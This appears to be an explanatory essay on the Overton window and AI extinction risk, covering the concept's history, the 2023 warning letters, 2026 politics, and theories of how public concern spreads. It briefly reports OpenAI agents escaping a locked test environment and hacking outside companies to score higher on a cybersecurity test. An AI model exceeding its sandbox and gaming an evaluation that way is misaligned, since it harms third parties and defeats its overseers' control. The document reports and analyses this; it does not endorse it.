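# The Overton Window and AI Extinction Risk: How Concern Spreads and Whether It Moves Votes

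## What is the Overton window?

The Overton window is the range of policies or positions that a politician can support in public at a given time without ruinous consequences, the most important of which is usually defeat at the next election. Political writers use the term to explain why legislators ignore some proposals for decades and then adopt them within a few years, or why a policy that wins elections in one country has no sponsor in another. Since at least 2023, writers have also applied it to the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity.

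An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The term therefore also covers a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. A 2022 survey asked AI experts how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI, leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10 percent, according to a New York Times column excerpted in *The Overton Window widens*, a 2023 forum post.

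Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most warnings about extinction concern superintelligence that its makers cannot control. Beall (2025) testified to a House committee that, besides the commercial AI race with China, there was a race toward superintelligence that pitted "humanity against time and our own creation."

### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. He developed the idea of the window in the mid-1990s to explain what a think tank is for. In the Center's first article on the subject for general readers, Russell (2006) reports Overton's view that the political climate constrains legislators however persuasive a think tank is, so a think tank should try to change that climate and leave direct advocacy of particular policies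 to others.

Overton planned a brochure to demonstrate this. Readers would slide a plastic rectangle with an opening cut in it along a scale. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life* recounts how Joseph Lehman, a colleague who later became the Center's president, used a yellow legal pad numbered from 0 to 100 to demonstrate the device to a reporter. Only the numbers from 30 to 60 showed through the opening. Anyone who wanted a 20 percent tax rate had to move the plastic until 20 came into view.

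Overton called this the "window of political possibilities." The Center began teaching it to staff of other think tanks in 1998. After Overton died in a plane crash in June 2003, Lehman and his colleagues renamed it the Overton window in his honor. Lehman built a presentation around it, and in 2010 the broadcaster Glenn Beck used the name for a bestselling novel.

Lehman (2010) gives the most exact definition in *'The Overton Window'*. All possible policies on one topic are arranged along a line from less free to more free, which for Overton meant from more government intervention to less. Overton drew the line vertically to avoid confusion with the left-right spectrum. The window is the range of neighboring policies that officeholders think they could support at a given time and still "survive the next election." It can move up or down the line, and it can widen or narrow.

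This definition concerns what officeholders believe about voters, and those beliefs can be wrong. It also concerns whether officeholders survive politically, rather than whether laws pass. Russell made the stronger claim that only initiatives inside the window will succeed, but Lehman's own example contradicts it. Lehman placed the federal health care bill of 2009 and 2010 outside the window, yet Congress passed it. He expected voters to punish officeholders for it at the polls afterward, and called this "Overton's Revenge."

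Overton thought the window moves mainly through slow change in a society's values and norms. Families, churches, workplaces, the media and think tanks all contribute to that change. Politicians rarely move the window and are, in the words of the Mackinac Center, "more followers than they are leaders." Lehman says social change comes first, then political change, then policy change. He cites Prohibition as a case in which a social movement was strong enough to win a national ban on alcohol but too weak to sustain it.

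Overton's favorite example was school choice in Michigan. By Russell's account, a Michigan politician in the 1980s could propose small changes to homeschooling rules but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. As residents learned about alternatives that had worked elsewhere, politicians found they could support charter schools without losing elections. The other edge of the window also moved, so that proposing to restrict homeschooling became risky. The story is a good illustration of the theory but weak evidence for it, because the Center had campaigned for these changes and Russell offers no measurements of opinion before or after.

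### Treviño's scale

The six-step scale that often accompanies the window is a later addition. Joshua Treviño, a Republican writer who then worked at another free-market think tank, published it in 2006, and a post on Daily Kos, a progressive site, reproduced most of his piece that May. Treviño wrote that an idea on its way to full legitimacy passes "roughly" through these steps: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. He judged that in Michigan, homeschooling had become popular, tuition tax credits sensible, and school vouchers acceptable, even though vouchers had recently suffered a heavy defeat there.

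Overton placed policies on his line according to their content, so a voucher program stays at the same point whatever people think of it. Treviño's steps sort policies by how people receive them, so the same program can move from radical to sensible without changing. Treviño set no thresholds between the steps, so two observers who disagree about whether an idea is radical or acceptable have no way to settle the matter. He told the Daily Kos post's author that the method creates political possibilities but does not in itself win elections or pass laws.

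The Daily Kos author drew a more aggressive lesson, that advocates who voice radical ideas make their less radical ideas look moderate. Many people now use "shifting the Overton window" to mean this tactic. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls it a "mutant" form of the original. Overton wanted to persuade people that an unpopular idea was good. In the mutant form, the extreme idea need not be good because it serves only as a contrast, just as an enormous soda at a movie theater makes the medium look reasonable.

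The essay's main evidence against the tactic is the slogan "abolish the police," which it says turned police reform into a subject that leading Democrats preferred to avoid. It concedes that Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign for single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan look fairly moderate. The essay attributes that effect to the merits of single-payer, which people could come to support for its own sake. Two anecdotes cannot establish when contrast helps or backfires, but they show that an extreme proposal can push the window in either direction.

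### Claims and policies

Overton applied the idea only to policies. Journalists often use the term more loosely, for the limits of acceptable talk on any subject, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*. The Mackinac Center complains that people often use it incorrectly. Lichtenberg (2026) used the looser sense in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writing that the window was "more open than ever on the AI apocalypse narrative."

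The looser use is reasonable if one distinguishes claims about the world, such as "AI could cause human extinction," from policies, such as "pause AI development." A politician can voice the claim but reject the policy, or adopt a policy that slows AI without mentioning the claim.

American politics in the summer and early fall of 2026 offers an example of both. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about the race toward superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, a hostile commentary by Nellis (2026), reports that Cruz argued against restraining the industry that same week, telling Politico that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones.

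Cruz had used the line before. When Elon Musk told him that machines had a 10 to 20 percent chance of taking over within ten years, Cruz judged the risk worth taking to beat China, Tribune News Service reported. By September 2026, then, a conservative senator could call the danger frightening without changing his position on what to do about it.

Congress as a whole showed a similar gap. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm among members on September 11, and Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that more of them were calling for regulation. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump remained opposed.

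Meanwhile, limits on data centers had gained political support without relying on the claim that AI could cause extinction. Over the summer, two governors who had earlier welcomed data centers, the Texas Republican Greg Abbott and the Pennsylvania Democrat Josh Shapiro, moved to pause or restrict new ones. Lichtenberg connects this to a broad public backlash, citing a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. Such limits may slow AI development somewhat, but a governor can defend them solely as a way to hold down household electricity bills.

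Public opinion splits in the same way. Concern here means what people report when a pollster asks whether a named danger worries them. An April 2023 survey linked from *The Overton Window widens* found that 46 percent of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, while 69 percent supported a six-month pause in AI development. So at least 23 percent of respondents supported the pause without reporting concern about extinction. They may have had other worries, such as jobs or misinformation, or they may have thought a six-month delay was a small sacrifice.

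### What journalists treat as debatable

Journalists, like politicians, police the limits of acceptable opinion. In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of reporting on Vietnam, the press scholar Daniel Hallin divided political discussion into three regions. The critic Jay Rosen describes Hallin's diagram as a doughnut in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel no duty to present another side. The ring is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and here journalists are expected to be balanced. The sphere of deviance, outside the ring, contains views that journalists leave out of the news or present as unacceptable.

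Hallin's spheres overlap with Overton's window, but the window depends on what voters will punish, while the spheres depend on what editors consider worth a hearing. These can differ. In the late 1990s, for example, most Americans thought Bill Clinton should neither resign nor be impeached, but a blogger Rosen quotes says Washington journalists treated that opinion as fringe. Rosen's explanation is that political reporters take their sense of consensus from the professional political class around them.

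Rosen also gives politicians a larger role than Overton did. He writes that candidates, especially presidential candidates, "can legitimize an issue just by talking about it," whereas Lehman considered such leadership rare. Both may be right, because a candidate who raises a topic can make reporters cover it without making voters more willing to accept a particular law.

A quick way to tell which sphere a claim belongs to is to check whether its opponents ignore it or argue with it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, Ball attacks the extinction claim as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The length of the argument suggests that editors regard the claim as a live controversy. *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, a 2019 New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda, similarly observes that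 opponents of "Medicare for all," the proposal for government health insurance for every American, were fighting it because they believed it could happen. The article adds that a shifting window does not mean that a policy will pass, or that it is any good.

Hallin's model dates from a time when a few newspapers and networks reached most of the public. In a reply to Rosen, Hallin agreed that the mass media had lost their central place since the Vietnam era, though he doubted that opinion on the internet was any closer to what the public thinks. With many separate audiences, a claim that is common sense on one podcast can be unmentionable on another.

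### Objections to the concept

Critics have good reasons to distrust claims that the window "has shifted." One is that there is no agreed way to measure it. *POW* (2025) tried to map the windows of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by instructing them to take extreme political positions and recording which views they would express. Even with this control over the models, the paper describes its result as a snapshot and notes a need for standardized metrics of where the boundaries lie. Politicians are harder to study because researchers can't instruct them to endorse a position, such as a ban on superintelligence, and record the response.

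The window also differs by audience. In a comment under the Slow Boring essay, a reader cites the writer David French to argue that the two American parties now have separate windows, which no longer overlap on many topics. If so, a single window is an average over groups that would punish a politician for opposite things. A politician may lose a primary over a position that would be safe in a general election.

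Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, call the validity of a single left-right scale uncertain, although they also found that different observers place political statements on such a scale fairly consistently. Overton's freedom scale avoids left and right but still has only one dimension, and it fits AI policy badly. A crash government program to build superintelligence before China and a permanent ban on building it would sit near each other on Overton's scale because both involve heavy state intervention, yet they are close to opposites for anyone worried about extinction.

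The objection that the window can be located only in hindsight is harder to answer. Rosen notes on PressThink that when a view passes from deviance into legitimate debate, "there is often no announcement." Lehman's definition has the same problem, because it refers to surviving an election that has not yet happened. In July 2010, Lehman had to wait for the fall elections to show whether supporters of the health care bill had overshot. Election results are also weak evidence of where the window lies, since politicians lose for many reasons at once. Anyone who infers the window from the results can always make the theory fit by saying that the winners' positions were inside it and the losers' outside.

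### Four observable measures

A more careful approach is to take one claim or policy at a time and record four things as they happen: who publicly supports it, what penalty they face for doing so, how many people agree, and how high a priority those people give it. Researchers then don't have to arrange different proposals on a single line, and they can keep separate records for each party or audience. Dating the records also leaves less room for hindsight. The first two measures describe the window itself, and the other two describe the public opinion that, in Overton's theory, moves it.

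The Overton window is wider for some speakers than for others. *The Overton Window widens* argued in 2023 that AI risk was becoming mainstream, citing major newspapers, the heads of AI companies, and famous people such as Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. A commenter replied that they knew of no American policymakers who had discussed existential risk from AI. Three years later, Lichtenberg wrote that the extinction claim had until then been mostly outside the window, largely because it had been absent from the Senate floor. The two accounts are compatible because journalists and executives were making the claim well before senators were. In between came witnesses such as Beall, who can say things to a committee that its members might not say themselves.

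The penalty for expressing views outside the window is the nearest thing to Overton's own definition, and *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) defines it precisely. In this computer simulation, each agent's attitude is a number on a scale centered on zero. A "hard" Overton window has a fixed width w, and an agent who expresses an attitude a loses a set amount of utility, the model's measure of well-being, if |a| > w/2. A "soft" window runs from the lowest to the highest attitude that the agent remembers hearing, and the agent incurs a separate penalty for expressing an attitude outside that range.

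In the soft version, speech alone can widen the window. The first agent to speak outside the range incurs the penalty, but anyone who remembers that statement can repeat it without penalty. Because the edges depend on memory, agents who have heard different things have different windows.

Researchers choose the size of the penalty in a simulation, but observers of real politics have to look for it in lost endorsements, primary challenges, hostile advertisements and defeats. Much of it leaves no trace, because people who fear the penalty stay silent. The penalty also depends on the speaker's circumstances. In September 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders holds a safe seat in Vermont and has built a career on positions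 to the left of his colleagues, so his bill is weak evidence of the penalty a senator in a closely divided state would face for the same proposal.

Polls are the third measure, but each result applies only to the question asked. In 2023, "Are you concerned about extinction from AI?" and "Do you support a pause?" produced figures 23 points apart, so a poll on concern about extinction doesn't measure support for a pause. Under Lehman's definition, politicians' impression of voters sets the window, and politicians don't always know the poll results.

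The last measure is salience, or how high people rank an issue relative to the others they care about. Polls can easily find high concern about an issue with low salience, because a pollster who asks about extinction has already brought up the subject. A voter may answer "very concerned" and then choose a candidate based on prices, immigration or party loyalty. A politician will probably lose little support by disregarding a worry that most voters share but few rank highly, but can lose a close race by opposing a small group that puts a single issue first.

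## How did AI extinction become a subject for politicians?

In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Neither man needed votes, and the remarks did them no visible harm. For most of the following decade, though, sustained discussion of the claim stayed in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and on specialist forums such as LessWrong, where few politicians would have come across it.

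Less famous people worried more about their reputations. *The Overton Window widens*, the forum post from early 2023, tried to reassure people who were nervous about saying that AI might overpower humanity, a "weird belief" that others might not take seriously. In the comments, a co-author of a press article it listed complained that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been speaking out for nearly a decade without changing public understanding.

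Members of Congress were only beginning to approach the subject. Another commenter in the thread noted that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had argued in The New York Times for a dedicated agency to regulate AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had tweeted that ChatGPT taught itself advanced chemistry, and added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Neither politician was warning of extinction. Critics called Murphy's account of the technology wrong or overblown, and he replied that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech." Most politicians can avoid that kind of ridicule over a technical point by leaving the subject alone.

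### The pause letter and the White House

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signers asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually "replace us." They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, but did not use the word "extinction."

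Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. Many people had kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers," he said, and his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, which in Overton's terms meant lowering the penalty for speaking. Six months after the letter, he judged the effort an overwhelming success, citing Senate hearings and politicians who now felt comfortable asking questions. However, he had a stake in that judgment, and the companies had kept building.

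Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had been warning about AI for some 20 years, thought the letter's proposal was far too weak. In a TIME article that week, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the most criticized passage, in which he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

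On March 30, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). When he asked about the letter, Jean-Pierre described the administration's existing blueprint for AI policy and a "comprehensive process" that was underway. Reporters laughed when he then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre returned to the process, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him "for the drama." The next reporter apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist detained in Russia.

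In a single exchange, the official answered a question about a pause in terms of policy but laughed when asked about extinction. The laugh made the headline of Asher's (2023) report, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. Nobody in the room suffered much for it, but a politician watching could easily see how such a question would be received.

### What people in the field feared

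People who shared Yudkowsky's worry disagreed about whether he had helped them. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* expected the article to fail and to damage the field's credibility with people who were sympathetic but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another objected to the proposed airstrikes by citing p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's plan might make sense to someone whose p(doom) was above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 percent.

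Others were less worried. One reader sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favored slowing down drastically. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky could lose credibility without discrediting everyone else, because so many well-known people were now discussing the risk from AI.

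The comments are decent evidence of what insiders feared, though four friends can't represent the public. Some insiders also doubted that the attention would last. In *Widening Overton Window*, a LessWrong discussion from the same spring, one participant urged organizations to use whatever political resources they had before the public "falls back asleep." Another predicted "tribal warfare" between people who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to speed it up.

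### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google," the German broadcaster DW reported. He denied that he had left to criticize the company, which he said had behaved very responsibly. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, nevertheless give the freedom to criticize Google as his main reason. Either way, he thought he could not speak freely and keep his job. At 75 he could give up the job, which a younger researcher might not have been able to do.

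Two weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman responded by discussing jobs. He later said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong."

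On May 30, 2023, people building AI publicly warned of extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, they declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers from the AI field, including Hinton, Altman and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter.

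The difference probably arose because signers of the pause letter had to support a policy that would have halted their employers' main work, while signers of the May statement endorsed a claim about the danger but no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message.

Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The center wrote in its preface that such worries can be hard to express, and that the statement should create common knowledge, meaning that people who share a view know that others share it, and know that those others know this too. This could plausibly widen the window, because the first executive to say "extinction" may look like a crank when speaking alone, but won't stand out if two rivals say it on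 the same day.

Officials soon adopted the language of extinction. Lieu, a sitting member of Congress, signed the statement. The UN Secretary-General said that the world must take the warnings seriously, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11*. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note. Neither the Secretary-General nor the Commission president has to win a popular election, so their willingness to speak is weak evidence of what voters would have tolerated.

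It is unclear how much of this the letters caused. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law among the events that followed the pause letter. But ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter, and legislators would have had reason to hold hearings on it anyway.

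### The opponents of 2023

Prominent scientists publicly disagreed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous." *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported his remark alongside a poll taken at a Yale summit, in which 42 percent of the chief executives surveyed agreed that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with Time, he made the narrower claim that there was "no existential risk with current AI systems." Many of his opponents would have agreed, since they were worried about later systems. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, was also skeptical of predictions he considered speculative and futuristic.

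Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president) made a more developed case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They say one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or altering the climate or habitat it depends on, and argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI with its power, chips and data centers, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive. To manage without people, it would first need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. People could therefore intervene at each step toward full automation. Richards and colleagues accept that extinction is possible, but say it is too unlikely to be a global priority and would draw attention from harms that AI already causes.

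They also used Yudkowsky's proposal to argue against the wider cause. If researchers really found extinction plausible, they ask, why not "preemptively bomb data centers" and outlaw the chips? Since most researchers would reject this, the essay concludes that they must regard the danger as remote. The inference is weak, because a person can put the risk at 10 percent and still expect bombing to make matters worse. But the argument was politically shrewd, because it made support for the most extreme proposal a test of whether anyone believed in the risk.

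The checkpoint argument is stronger, but it assumes that somebody will be able to stop when a checkpoint arrives. Three years later, employees of the leading companies said publicly that nobody yet had the tools to stop.

### Retreat in 2024 and early 2025

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether the warnings could become law. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety testing of advanced models and made companies legally liable for harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues regard the bill as alarmist, but the passage they quote refers to "catastrophic harms," a term that covers large accidents and attacks that would not cause human extinction.

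National governments changed their tone soon afterward. Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." That month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In 2023 Altman had supported government licenses for makers of the most advanced models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

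Bareis and colleagues give a different account of these years, in which Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the center of American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with what Vance said in Paris.

Leaders moved from extinction to subjects they preferred, chiefly economic growth and competition with China, and nobody punished them for the change. None of the officials who had spoken of extinction in 2023 seems to have lost a position because of it, so the retreat does not show that the claim had become dangerous to voice. A count of the politicians speaking about extinction would have suggested that the Overton window was narrowing, even though the penalty for speaking had perhaps barely changed.

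### The return

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass their makers. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. The following month, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario and was worried about such things. When asked about a pause, he wondered whether China would pause too. He could take the scenario seriously in public, three months after the Paris summit, because doing so didn't commit him to any action.

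That September a major publisher released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its title is close to the line that had made the White House press corps laugh two and a half years earlier.

The Future of Life Institute followed in October with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures early on and described the signers as the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, political figures from left and right, and Glenn Beck, whose novel had popularized the name of the Overton window. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015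 signatures.

The political range of the signers is better evidence about the Overton window than their number, because most people risk nothing by adding their names to a website. A Republican who worries about looking like a progressive on this subject can point to Beck, and a Democrat who worries about looking like a conservative can point to signers on the left.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Events in 2026 made the danger easier to describe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the sequence. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two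 outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)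 that many signers did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

They asked the government because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. An employee can therefore support a coordinated slowdown while helping their company go as fast as possible.

Signing the letter carried much less professional risk than speaking out had in 2023, when Hinton left his employer to speak freely. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Its signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and now worked at Anthropic. Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

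Most of their colleagues did not sign. On the evening of publication, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of the staff counted at Google and DeepMind, according to a tally reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the AI commentator thezvi. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, and those totals include many people who do no research on AI. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been cautious or not seen the letter.

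The joint text does not mention extinction, which also shows what the organizers thought such a group would sign. According to thezvi, people with quite different views of the danger could join because the text left out the full scale of the threat and said "pacing" instead of "pause". Soares called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that it soft-pedaled the danger. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, while signers had in mind machines replacing humanity.

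In 2023 the industry's leaders had named extinction without proposing a policy, but this time they made a proposal that did not mention extinction. A likely reason is that a request to government needs allies who would not all accept the same account of the danger. It is less likely that the word had again become risky to use, since some signers were blunter in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down," and his colleague Micah Carroll raised the possibility of an indefinite ban.

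The Trump administration was already holding back some advanced models on security grounds. Nolan reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The government had intervened more directly than in 2023, but it had not endorsed the extinction claim.

### Legislators

By December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is the best-known count of legislators who have spoken up. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, so a politician could sign it without personally predicting anything. Some supporters were members of the House of Lords, who never face an election, so the total overstates how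 many politicians risked losing votes.

In the United States, some of the clearest language came from state legislators, who have to answer to voters, unlike the Secretary-General or a member of the Lords. In a letter dated September 4, 2026, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the recent behavior of AI models "a warning shot to us all." They urged AI companies to work together, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

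## How does worry about a risk spread through a population?

Politicians who warn about AI in public are partly guessing what voters already think and what they could come to think. Social scientists have several models of how a worry passes from a few people to many, most of them developed decades ago to explain elections, riots, the spread of new farming methods and fear of pollution. The models are easy to confuse, but they explain different changes, each of which can happen without the others: a person may come to believe AI is dangerous, become willing to say so, rank the danger above other problems, or repeat a trusted politician's view to a pollster.

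### Opinion leaders

In the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied how the mass media affected voters, and found that conversations with certain acquaintances mattered more. *His Master's Voice* (Katz, 2022) recalls the suspicion that these "opinion leaders" followed political news more closely than the people they influenced. This led to the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that ideas travel from the media to opinion leaders, who pass them on to people who pay less attention. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the hypothesis in *Personal Influence* (1955). Opinion leaders in this sense are usually colleagues, relatives or neighbors, and rarely celebrities.

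Katz reviewed the early tests of two-step flow in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and concluded that they largely supported the hypothesis but also refined it. The hypothesis was hard to test mainly because ordinary surveys sample people who don't know one another, so they don't record who talked to whom. Polls about AI have the same limitation. If concern rises among people who never read about AI, a poll alone can't show whether they heard about it from a friend or briefly on television.

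The two-step flow predicts that after a well-publicized warning about AI, concern will rise first among people who follow technology news, then among their friends and coworkers, and barely at all among people who don't know anyone who follows it. If people without such contacts became worried just as quickly, the model would be wrong about AI. The reader who sent Yudkowsky's TIME article to four friends in 2023 was acting as an opinion leader, with mixed results. Podcast hosts are harder to classify because they reach millions of people directly, but listeners may trust them as they would a friend.

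### Coverage and priorities

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked what concerned these voters most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and found that the answers closely matched the issues emphasized in the news the voters were getting. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw proposed that readers judge an issue's importance partly by how much space a story gets and where it appears. They wrote only that the media "may well determine" the important issues of a campaign. That caution was justified, because their sample was small and came from one town, and editors may also choose stories about what their readers already care about.

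Agenda-setting theory is about salience, or how much importance people give an issue. A newspaper that puts AI on its front page every day may lead more people to name AI as an important problem without convincing any of them that it could cause extinction. The theory predicts that AI will rise on the public's list of priorities after coverage increases and fall when editors turn to other subjects.

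Researchers later extended agenda-setting theory from issues to the attributes of issues. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) note that this brought it closer to the study of framing, which means presenting a subject through one aspect, such as presenting AI in terms of jobs or extinction. Under the extended theory, a year of stories about AI companies' share prices would make AI prominent as a business subject but do little to draw attention to extinction.

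The evidence up to late 2025 only partly supports the idea that coverage raises an issue's rank among people's concerns without changing their conclusions about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that changed little over several years of heavy coverage. This is consistent with coverage not changing people's conclusions. But coverage should also have raised AI's rank, and in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

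Internet searches followed a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the one-sentence extinction statement and Britain's AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers do want campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead of extinction, and people can worry about something without searching for it. Still, three years of coverage did little to make AI a public priority, which is hard to explain if coverage alone sets priorities. Most of the stories may have treated AI as a product, or wars and prices may have received even more coverage.

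### Cues from politicians

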